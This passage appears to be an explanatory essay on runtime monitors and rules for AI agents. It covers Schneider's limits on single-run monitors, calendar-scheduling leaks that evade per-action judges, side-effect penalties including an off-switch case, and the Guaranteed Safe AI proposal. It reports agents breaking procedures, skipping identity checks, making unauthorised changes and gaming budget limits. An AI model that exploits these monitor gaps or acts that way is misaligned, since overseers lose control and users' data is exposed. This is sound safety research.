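Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, report an even higher rate. Their tool, AgentPex, uses an AI model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check transcripts against them. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

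That figure sounds worse than it is. For one airline run, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps, so the agent had many chances to break one. Across all the Claude runs, 449 of the 723 violations were for writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call. In one run, the agent lost points for telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". But AgentPex also found seven cases where another model, o4-mini, skipped a required identity check before changing an account. All the models in this study are old, and newer ones may follow procedures better.

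### The case for rules about paths

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that organisations should write rules about an agent's whole path. Reading a customer database and emailing someone outside the company are each usually harmless, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking data. Ordinary permissions can't separate the harmless cases from the leaks, because the agent needs permission for both actions.

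In one of the paper's examples, a financial firm must keep its advisers, who know about pending deals, apart from its traders. An agent on the advisory side reads deal data and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but the exchange crosses the barrier between the two departments.

Kaptein and colleagues propose a gate that scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 based on the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed step, and a record that all the organisation's agents share. One of their rules blocks any external action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears earlier in the path. Another calculates a score when an agent sends data out, by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has read by the top of the scale. An agent that has read level 3 data on a scale up to 4 would score 0.75.

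The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and at least two of its authors belong to Kyvvu, a company that sells this kind of gate. It also contains a good reply to its own argument. Rereading the whole path before every step would be slow, so the proposed gate stores a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether anyone has given approval, and the number of steps. Kaptein and colleagues say these values are enough to apply all their example rules exactly. But if a gate needs only these stored values and the proposed action, the company can count the values as part of the state, and the rule about the path becomes a rule about the state.

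### Putting the history into the state

Computer scientists call such a value a history variable. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, give rules for adding history variables to a formal description of a system, so that the description also records earlier steps but still describes the same behaviours.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a small example, a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A history variable starts at 0 and changes to 1 the first time the program reads a file. A monitor only has to reject attempts to send while the variable is 1. It doesn't need to record which file the program read, or when.

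The same method works for any rule that a finite sequence of steps can break. If *x* is the present state, the company can add a complete log *h*, to which every step appends an entry. The rule is then a condition on the pair (*x*, *h*), and the induction argument for staying inside a safe set applies to it. Usually a much smaller record will do:

| Rule about the path | What to record | Resulting state constraint |
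|---|---|---|
| A manager approves each payment before it goes out. | The supplier, amount, order number and time of each approval | Every payment has its own matching approval with an earlier time. |
| The agent sends no outside email after reading the customer list. | Whether the agent has read the list in this session | If the agent has read the list, its outside email is switched off. |
| After moving a meeting, the agent tells every attendee before it does anything else. | Which attendees have not heard yet | While anyone is still on that list, every tool except email is locked. |

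The approval record needs to tie each approval to one named payment and show when that payment has used it up. The rule in Kaptein and colleagues' paper requires only that an approval appear somewhere earlier in the path, so a manager's approval of a $40 taxi fare would also permit a $4,000 transfer.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a history record on a live agent. The agent, based on the open model Qwen3-30B, handled a calendar whose owner had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but several together could exceed the limit. The researchers ran the task 60 times under each of three conditions:

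| Guard | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the purpose of the task | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up the disclosures so far and blocks any that would exceed the limit | 0 of 60 |

The second guard made no measurable difference, because each action was acceptable on its own. The third guard works like the project budget, with a running total and a limit. It blocked nothing in 120 runs of harmless control tasks, so strictness alone does not explain its success. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so how much a company gains from the record depends on the model it uses.

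### Keeping the record true

Records of past events have to exist before anyone needs them. The company can measure its bank balance on any day, but if nobody recorded whether the manager approved a payment, no later measurement of the accounts will recover that fact. An analyst therefore has to predict which events will matter later, which is easier for approvals than for most things.

As with the budget log, the agent must not be able to write the record. The tool in which the manager gives approval should create the mark, and the payment service should read it from there. Schneider, like Anderson, requires that the observed program be unable to change the monitor's variables and that the monitor receive a complete account of the program's steps.

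Completeness is hard to achieve when the agent has a shell. To enforce "no sending after reading", the monitor has to recognise every way of reading and every way of sending, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". This again requires an endless list of commands. As with the ledger, the company can avoid most of this problem by recording at the resource. The file server logs when the agent's account opens the customer list, whichever command the agent used.

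The record also fails if a single script opens the list and sends it out, and the gate treats that script as one step. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a sandbox that exposes each system call as a separate step, but say that connecting it to their gate is an open engineering problem.

When several agents work together, the record has to pass between them. Suppose the accounts agent asks a second agent to read the customer list and summarise it. The summary may contain customers' names, even though the first agent has never opened the list. Kaptein and colleagues think that at least the highest sensitivity level should pass back with the answer, and leave open what else should. Kyvvu's gate shares its record between agents with a short delay, so it may miss a violation when many agents act at once.

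Even an accurate record may show less than it seems to. For example, a status of "Approved" shows only that a manager clicked a button, perhaps without reading the request.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Schneider's paper is best known for a general result about which rules a monitor can enforce. The result covers monitors that follow one run of a program step by step and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls, reference monitors and most of the gates described earlier work this way. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

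Schneider derives three conditions that any rule must meet if such a monitor is to enforce it:

1. The rule must judge each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
2. If the rule forbids a run as it stands now, no continuation may make the run acceptable. The program might stop at any moment, so a monitor can't let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope of a good ending.
3. Every run that breaks the rule must break it after a finite number of steps.

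A rule that meets all three is a safety property. In the usual notation, where *S* is the set of permitted runs:

> If a run *t* is not in *S*, then *t* has a finite beginning *m* such that no run that starts with *m* is in *S*.

"No payment without prior approval" is a safety property because once a run includes an unapproved payment, no later approval can undo the violation.

"The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is a liveness property, meaning that whatever has happened so far, some continuation could still satisfy it. If an invoice has been waiting for a month, the agent might still pay it tomorrow. No finite record proves a violation, so a monitor never reaches a point where it would be right to step in.

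The company can replace "eventually" with "within 30 days". A finite run can break that rule, so it is a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it by stopping the agent, because the clock keeps running. Schneider makes this point about limits on waiting time. A monitor can enforce a limit on program steps, since stopping the program stops the count, but it can't enforce a limit in seconds. The rule that the newest backup must be less than 24 hours old needs a scheduled job for the same reason.

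A monitor also can't fully enforce the rule about telling attendees. Doshi and colleagues require an email to every attendee immediately after each change to a meeting. A monitor can block the agent's other actions until the emails have gone out. But if the agent moves the meeting and then stops, there is no action to block, and the attendees turn up at the wrong time. A monitor that could send the emails itself would solve this, but it would also have to write them.

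### Requirements on several runs at once

Some rules fail Schneider's first condition because they depend on many runs taken together. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the example of a service whose average response time over all its runs must stay below one second. One slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast, so nobody can judge it alone.

An ordinary rule about runs can be written as the set of runs it permits. Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of permitted *systems*, where a system is the set of all runs it could produce. Defining rules over systems matters most for secrecy, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the system would have output if the secret had been different. That output belongs to another run, which may never take place.

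Their paper describes a program that outputs 0, outputs 1, or outputs a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. It satisfies the rule "the possible outputs do not depend on the secret", since both 0 and 1 are always possible. Removing some of its runs can leave a program that always outputs the secret bit, which breaks the rule even though every remaining run was permitted before. Removing runs can never break a safety property, but it can break some secrecy rules. Gates work by removing runs, so a gate could in principle create the violation it was meant to prevent.

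Some other hyperproperties are *k*-safety hyperproperties, meaning that *k* finite runs are always enough to prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider show that a system satisfies such a hyperproperty exactly when *k* copies of it, running side by side, satisfy a corresponding safety property. With two copies, the combined state contains the state of each, so a rule comparing them is a condition on the combined state.

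Enlarging the state works again here, but only where somebody can run the second copy. The company can do this in a test by giving two copies of its agent the same task with different secrets, whereas in live use there is only one agent, with one calendar and one set of secrets.

### A calendar agent and a confidential interview

Pandey and colleagues apply this theory to an assistant that is scheduling a team meeting. The user has agreed to share when they are free or busy, but not why. Suppose slots 10 and 11 are free and another slot is busy. If the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10. If it is a confidential job interview, the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are polite, accurate and within the user's permission. But a colleague who knew the assistant's habits could infer from the offer of slot 11 that the user had an interview.

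The rule that this assistant breaks compares two runs, *t* and *t*′:

> If low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

Here low(*t*) is the task and other non-sensitive inputs, and hi(*t*) is the sensitive context, in this case the full calendar. D keeps only the part of the calendar that the assistant may use for its offer, which is whether each slot is free. The disclosure is obs(*t*), and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered. So two runs with the same task and the same free slots must produce the same offer, but the assistant's two runs produce different ones.

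Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor of single runs detects no violation of this rule if it never raises a false alarm. The proof is short:

1. Compare any run with itself. Its task, its free slots and its offer are all equal to themselves, so the rule holds. A single run, taken alone, never breaks it.
2. A monitor that raises an alarm on a single run is therefore raising a false alarm. If the monitor never does that, it lets every run pass.
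3. It lets both runs of a violating pair pass as well, so it detects nothing.

The argument holds however intelligent the monitor is and however much of the run it can examine, but it depends on a strict definition of "false alarm". Suppose the assistant wrote in its reasoning that it was avoiding slot 10 because of the interview. A person who read that would have good grounds to object, but the objection would count as a false alarm because the run by itself is compliant. The theorem rules out a single-run monitor that makes no mistakes of this kind, but it allows one that catches some leaks and is sometimes wrong.

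The researchers also showed the two runs to nine AI models acting as judges. When the models judged one action at a time, eight of them blocked nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in three. Kimi-K2.6 also blocked something in one of 30 trials with no leak, so its three blocks probably reflect general caution. When the models judged both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

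Real agents make comparison harder because the same model may offer different slots for the same input. A harmless assistant might pick slot 10 or 11 at random, while a leaky one picks 11 when there is an interview and 10 otherwise. An offer of slot 11 fits both. So does one pair of runs with different offers, since the harmless assistant produces such a pair half the time. Over ten runs with an interview and ten without, the leaky assistant matches the secret all twenty times, which the harmless one would do in about one in a million such sets of runs. Comparison can show that a leak is very likely, but it never gives the certainty of a broken fingerprint on a ledger.

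To see whether agents leak in this way in practice, Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling runs. They found no leak, which puts the rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a significant leak, but when they read the outputs, they found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their program had been counting a word that happened to vary. An auditor who uses the wrong α finds leaks that don't matter or misses those that do.

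According to the paper, a company can detect this in three ways: accept false alarms, audit the agent offline with varied secrets, or compare runs during use. Prevention is simpler. If the program that proposes times receives only the free and busy slots, the reason for a busy slot can't influence its offer. "The scheduling account cannot read event titles" is an ordinary state constraint, which the company can check without comparing runs. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer use the reason to help the user, for example by leaving an hour to recover after an interview.

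The size of the secret matters too. A choice between two slots reveals at most one bit, which is enough to reveal an interview. The accounts company's five-megabyte customer list is 40 million bits. Leaking it through the choice of meeting times would take an agent at least 40 million meetings, so to protect the list, the company should worry about files and emails first.

### Labels on data

Most systems that claim to control the flow of information label each piece of data, for example as "public" or "confidential". Anything derived from several pieces gets the strictest of their labels, and a gate stops confidential data from reaching the wrong recipient. Tether, the system that runs shell commands in a copy first, works this way. A label is a history variable that records where the data came from, so the gate can check the current label instead of reconstructing the past.

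Labels replace the secrecy rule with a stricter one. Schneider notes in the same paper that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a different policy, which rules out such flow but also forbids harmless behaviour. The extra strictness can be severe for an AI agent, because everything it reads goes into the same context and any of it might affect the next sentence it writes. If the accounts agent looks up one customer's address, a cautious system must treat every email the agent writes afterwards as confidential, including a note to a supplier about printer paper.

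A less cautious system labels only text that the agent has visibly copied or derived from a confidential source. It lets through the note about printer paper and also the offer of slot 11, which contains no words from the calendar entry. According to Pandey and colleagues, even Fides, the strongest label-based system in their survey, does not prevent leaks through an agent's choices. They judged Fides and five other guards from their published designs, without running them. The less cautious version may still be the better choice for a company that mainly fears having its customer list copied.

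Doshi and colleagues arrive at labels through hazard analysis. Their version of STPA starts with the people an agent affects and what each of them values, turns those values into possible losses, and works from those losses towards requirements for the agent. For their calendar agent, the analysis produces the two rules from the beginning of the report. One covers where private details may flow and the other covers the order of tool calls, but neither limits what the calendar itself may contain.

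To enforce such rules, Doshi and colleagues propose four lists: flows that the system always blocks, flows that it requires, flows that it allows without asking, and flows that need the user's confirmation. The lists can conflict. For example, one cautious option in the paper is to block all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events, which is Schneider's "no sending after reading." But the agent has to list events to find a clash and email the attendees after resolving it, so it could never do its job properly under this option. Doshi and colleagues also suggest hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes, or allowing only emails that follow an approved template.

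Under the proposal, each tool that connects through the MCP standard would have to provide labels that describe what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the system could ask the user.

So far they have built a formal model of this design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, and no AI agent took part in the test. Alloy's analyser examined every possible run up to a fixed length. It quickly found runs in which private data reached an outside email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The modelled agent could still create a meeting, move it and notify the participants under the rules. The labels make it possible to define a leak in the model as a condition that is either true or false in a given state.

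The result therefore depends on the labels being right. If a calendar tool marks the title of a medical appointment as public, the email goes out without breaking any rule. Doshi and colleagues expect that a company can trust the labels on tools it wrote itself. For tools from an open market, they say someone would first have to certify the labels or check them against the tool's code.

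## Hazardous states that nobody listed

The accounts agent's company gave up on listing dangerous commands because the list had no end. It now lists bad states instead, but that list can be incomplete too. For example, nobody wrote down "a supplier stops delivering because the agent has sent it eleven reminders about one receipt", so no permission, gate or alarm guards against it.

### How fast the two lists grow

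The objection is correct, but the two lists grow at different speeds. Suppose the company changes what the agent can do:

| Change | New entries in a list of actions | New hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A second payment tool | Every way of misusing it | None, because the budget covers money spent through any tool |
| A chat account | Every way of misusing it | None, but the scan for copies of the customer list must now cover the chat service |
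| Responsibility for payroll | Every payroll command | Staff are paid late, tax is wrong, or colleagues can read each other's salaries |

A new tool usually adds only to the list of actions, while a new domain adds to the list of hazards as well. Companies add tools far more often than they give an agent work in a new domain, so the list of hazards is easier to keep up to date. Adding a tool still takes some work, because a gate needs information about the tool's effects and the measurements may need to cover more places.

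A more capable model complicates this comparison. It can generate new commands for the same shell, which lengthens the list of actions without any change in tools. It may also reach hazardous states that the analyst left out as unrealistic.

Forgetting a hazard also does more harm than forgetting a command, because it leaves every route to the bad state open instead of one. But the company has a better way to look for missing hazards. It can ask its staff, customers and suppliers what they stand to lose, whereas no group of people could tell it every command a shell accepts.

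### Changes that the task does not mention

Most unlisted hazards arise as side effects of ordinary work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) relates side effects to the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. Anyone who describes an action in logic has to state both what it changes and what it leaves alone. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take almost 50,000 statements like "this action does not affect that fact". The usual shortcut is to assume that anything left out of the description stays the same.

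That assumption doesn't hold in the real world. When the accounts agent pays an invoice, it changes the bank balance and the order's status, both of which appear in the company's constraints. It also changes the supplier's cash flow, the bank's record of the company's habits, and perhaps how soon the supplier ships the next order.

A strict remedy is to turn the assumption into a rule, so that nothing may change except what the company has listed for the task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this standard to 11 AI models on 201 office tasks. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares it with the changes the agent made:

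> collateral damage = changes made − (changes authorised + permitted bookkeeping)

The minus sign removes the permitted changes from the set. The only permitted bookkeeping is marking an email as read after replying to it, moving it or handling it similarly. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint, and four of the 11 models also add a comment to a linked internal ticket. The comment counts as collateral damage, even though the client gets the requested reply.

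Of the runs that reached their goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. That figure includes ambiguous tasks, where the agent should have asked a question and the benchmark automatically counted the goal as met. On the remaining tasks, which had clear instructions, it was 4.1%.

People did not always agree with the strict standard. Three annotators judged 106 possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28. The majority agreed with the program on 72 of the other 78. In the remaining six, the program flagged a change that most annotators thought the user had authorised.

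The rule would cause more trouble for the accounts agent. Suppose the company asks it to obtain a missing receipt and authorises one email to the supplier, one new file in the receipts folder and one update to the order record. The supplier replies that it overcharged the company by $40 and attaches a credit note. The agent should file the note and correct the amount owed, but neither change is on the list. The company could add credit notes to the list, but the next supplier might ask for a delivery address. Before each job, the company would have to predict everything useful the agent might discover.

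An agent can ask a person about each unexpected change, but it may then complete fewer tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tests an instruction to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside the company or changing anything the user hasn't named. On 115 tasks chosen mainly for their difficulty, the instruction reduced the share of GPT-5.4's runs with collateral damage from 18.3% to 5.2%, but goal completion fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Each run ended when the agent asked a question, so it might have completed some of the unfinished tasks if a person had answered.

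### Penalising change in general

Another approach allows unlisted changes but makes them costly. A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions to collect reward, so the designer can subtract a penalty for its effect on the world:

> total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is a comparison state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The function *d* measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The agent can then break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but has reason to walk around a vase if breaking it would save only a second. A fixed rule against irreversible change would forbid breaking either.

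Krakovna and colleagues propose a measure for *d*, relative reachability, which counts the options that the agent has closed off:

> d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline, *s*) − R(current, *s*), 0)

The sum covers every state *s* in S, the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. In its simplest form, R(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*, and 0 if it can't.

A folder with three files, each either present or permanently deleted, has eight possible states. An agent that has done nothing can reach all eight. After it deletes one file, it can reach only the four states without that file, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After it deletes all three, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 7/8, or 0.875. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases.

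The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares:

| Baseline | Conveyor belt carrying sushi to a customer | Rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. | The agent saves the vase. |
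| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent leaves the sushi alone. | The agent saves the vase, collects the reward and puts it back on the belt to break. |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | The agent leaves the sushi alone. | The agent saves the vase. |

These results are for relative reachability with discounting, which gives distant states less weight. An accounts agent with the second baseline might cancel an unwanted subscription, collect its reward, and then resubscribe to return the world to how it would have been.

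The third baseline solves both problems but can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch such effects, the designer has to predict what would follow from each state if the agent then did nothing. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, inaction leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

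Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random:

> penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, nothing)|
>
> adjusted reward = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary function *i* after taking an action in state *s*. The scale is usually the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking expensive equipment lowers many Q-values at once. In one test, five random auxiliary functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour, which suggests that many different goals depend on the same things in the environment.

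The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. It therefore penalises useful changes too. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run and reduced every Q-value to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the agent's reward for finishing was 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67, this reward was 0.33. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

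The simplest version also failed a test with an off-switch. Suppose the agent gets one point for every step it stays on, and has two steps to disable the switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling it now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing disabling the switch with continuing to do nothing, which would give a penalty of 250 but requires a model of the environment.

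Neither method is close to practical use for an accounts agent. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond gridworlds. Both methods also require the designer to choose the variables that describe the state, even though the designer doesn't have to list the bad states. If those variables don't include what outsiders have read, sending the customer list to a stranger counts as closing off no options and incurs no penalty.

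*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the second formula for language-model agents by replacing Q-values with scores from weaker AI models. In the paper's test, a coding agent's most thorough solution contained a planted security flaw about half the time. Ten reviewers scored each solution, and the penalty was the total difference between those scores and the scores for a minimal, safe solution. The system raised the penalty's weight after each flawed choice and lowered it after each safe one.

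With a target of 5%, the system chose a flawed solution in 5.0% of 300 tasks and solved 14.3% of them. Always choosing the minimal solution solved 12.0%, and always choosing the most thorough one solved 29.0% but was flawed 55.0% of the time. The system has to learn after each choice whether harm occurred, so it can't adjust to a kind of harm that nobody recognises. Overman and Bayati also say the system isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average rate.

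### What people do after reading a message

Some hazards lie outside the system the company has modelled. Suppose the agent emails a supplier that "the March order is closed", meaning the company has paid for it. A clerk at the supplier takes this to mean "cancelled" and sells the goods to someone else. The ledger, the budget and the customer list are in order, and the email contains nothing false or confidential. The harm depends on the clerk's decisions, which no transition model includes.

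The company could try to include readers in the model. If the model includes every possible reaction, every email counts as unsafe, because some reaction would violate a constraint. If it leaves out misreading, the clerk's email passes the check and the goods are still lost. The company has to decide which reactions are plausible, with much less evidence than an engineer has when predicting how a pump will behave.

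The company can instead limit the effects a message can have. It already tells suppliers that only a numbered purchase order binds it, and it could add that only a numbered form cancels one. If the clerk misread the email, he or she would still have no form to act on. This works for routine business with known partners, but it would not help if the agent upset a customer or persuaded the finance manager that a warning was a false alarm.

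### Proving safety over a model of the world

A more ambitious proposal is to model everything relevant to safety, including people. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of methods that each have three parts: a world model that predicts how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They share Anderson's view that testing alone can't show that a system is safe, and add that conditions change after deployment.

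The paper ranks versions of each part. Specifications range from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. The accounts agent's constraints are at about level 3, which covers handwritten rules for limited properties. World models range from untested assumptions to models that engineers have derived from the laws of physics. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, but someone still has to decide which behaviours to include.

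A model can also include a bound on its chance of error. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, that is 99% for ten steps but 37% for a thousand. A long-running agent therefore needs an extremely accurate model for the guarantee to be useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can allow for its own errors in this way. Another, which seems right, is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. The third is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because an agent needs to find just one plan that works and can correct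 its mistakes on the way, whereas a proof has to cover everything that might happen.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, names a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds and an essay by Andrew Dickson as the most substantive critiques. The main dispute is whether a model can be both sound, meaning that it leaves out no real possibility, and narrow enough to prove anything useful. One commenter on the post asks for a sketch of "a sound overapproximation of human psychology". Another calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, but supports monitoring agents while they run. A third considers most of the plan premature but would keep the part about making software more secure.

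The main public programme based on these ideas has since moved in that direction. ARIA, a British research funding agency, launched Safeguarded AI with Dalrymple as its director. The programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a model and a specification. In November 2025, it dropped a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

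In *Safeguarded AI*, an updated plan from May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, reports moving the £18 million for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness. In such a case, much of the "world" is computer code, which engineers can describe exactly. A file server built this way would protect the company's ledger very well but would not help with the supplier's clerk.

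AI systems that write proofs quickly make this work easier, but the proofs are only as good as the specifications. Ammann expects people to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions as proof becomes automatic. AI can help draft them, but not yet reliably, judging by the evidence in the review by Dantas and colleagues. On one benchmark, AI models translated plain-language planning problems into a formal language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but even a perfect translation would omit any hazard missing from the original text.

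### Pressure on a limit

An unlisted state is more dangerous when the agent has a reason to reach it. Suppose the company asks the agent to get as much as possible for the project while keeping the total under $4,900. The best plan usually spends almost exactly $4,900. If the measured total can be $150 too low, the true total may exceed $5,000 whenever the measured one is above $4,850. If the measured total were equally likely to fall anywhere between $3,000 and $4,900, it would be above $4,850 in about one project in 38, but an agent that spends up to the limit would put it there every time.

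The agent can also shift costs to places the limit doesn't cover. It could buy cheap printers that need expensive ink, charge a cable to another project, or sign a contract whose first payment falls due after the project closes. It can do this without intending any harm. If only one of two useful offers fits under the limit, the agent picks that one, which may fit partly because the total leaves out some of its cost.

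A yes-or-no limit also gives the agent no reason to hold back after crossing it. If the project is already $1 over budget, spending another $1,000 violates no additional constraint. The older reachability measure had this weakness in one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds. Moving a box out of the way in any direction was irreversible, so every route received the maximum penalty. The agent took the shortest route, which left the box stuck in a corner. Gates with a recovery rule avoid this by requiring the overrun to shrink.

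There is little direct evidence about how language-model agents behave under this kind of pressure. One agent saved a vase and then put it back to break, which is a clear case of optimisation against a measurement, but this happened in a simulated room with a few squares.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in a footnote, which is to use specifications that a system can satisfy completely, "to relieve optimisation pressure". The company could ask for twelve named items of adequate quality instead of as much as possible. Once the agent has bought them, it gains nothing by searching for gaps in the budget rule. The company can also audit a few variables that no constraint covers, such as repair costs and complaints from suppliers, and add a constraint when one starts to worsen.

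### Learning rules from labelled runs

Audits and complaints produce examples of bad behaviour, and software can turn examples into rules. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that starts with rules written by experts and revises them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. For each domain, the system builds the rules from a library of 16 to 24 true-or-false tests, such as "this command deletes files" or "the robot is near a danger zone".

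AutoSpec collects the safe runs that the current rules flag and the unsafe runs they miss. A logic program then looks for the smallest combination of tests that separates the two groups. AutoSpec uses the result to add or remove a condition, or to add an exception or a new rule. It keeps the revision only if it scores better on the labelled runs.

In the paper's running example, the first rule flags every script that uses the network. It flags nine harmless scripts that install software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for installers. The revised rule still misses a script that steals passwords less directly, so AutoSpec adds a rule for scripts that read credentials and contact an outside host.

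Ma and colleagues tested the system on 191 runs of agents executing code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed cases:

| Method | F1, code | F1, robots |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' rules | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| An AI model shown ten labelled examples | 0.813 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 0.933 |
| AutoSpec, in a separate test on new tasks | 0.957 | 0.842 |

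The last row is the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. The paper says the robot result of 0.933 came from separate test runs, but its error counts imply 52 unsafe runs, which is every unsafe run in the data. The code test may also have been too easy. Ma and colleagues told an AI model to generate the safe runs without triggering the security tests, and AutoSpec then used tests of that kind to tell safe runs from unsafe ones.

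The learned rules are short enough for people to check. Ten practitioners rated the rules 4.83 out of 5 for being easy to modify, compared with 2.73 for the AI model's decisions.

AutoSpec can't create new tests. If the library has no test for who can read a file, AutoSpec can't learn a rule that protects the customer list, however many labelled leaks it is given. Each rule also applies to one event at a time, so it can link reading a password at one step to sending a message at another only if someone has written a test that uses the history.

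It also depends on people recognising the harm. If reviewers approve runs in which the agent pesters suppliers, those runs count as safe. Any rule that flags them then looks too strict, and AutoSpec may add an exception that permits behaviour the company would later regret.

When reviewers have labelled a run unsafe and no combination of tests separates it from the safe runs, Ma and colleagues treat this as a sign that the library lacks a test. The company would then know that something it has never measured made the run unsafe, and could examine that run to find it.
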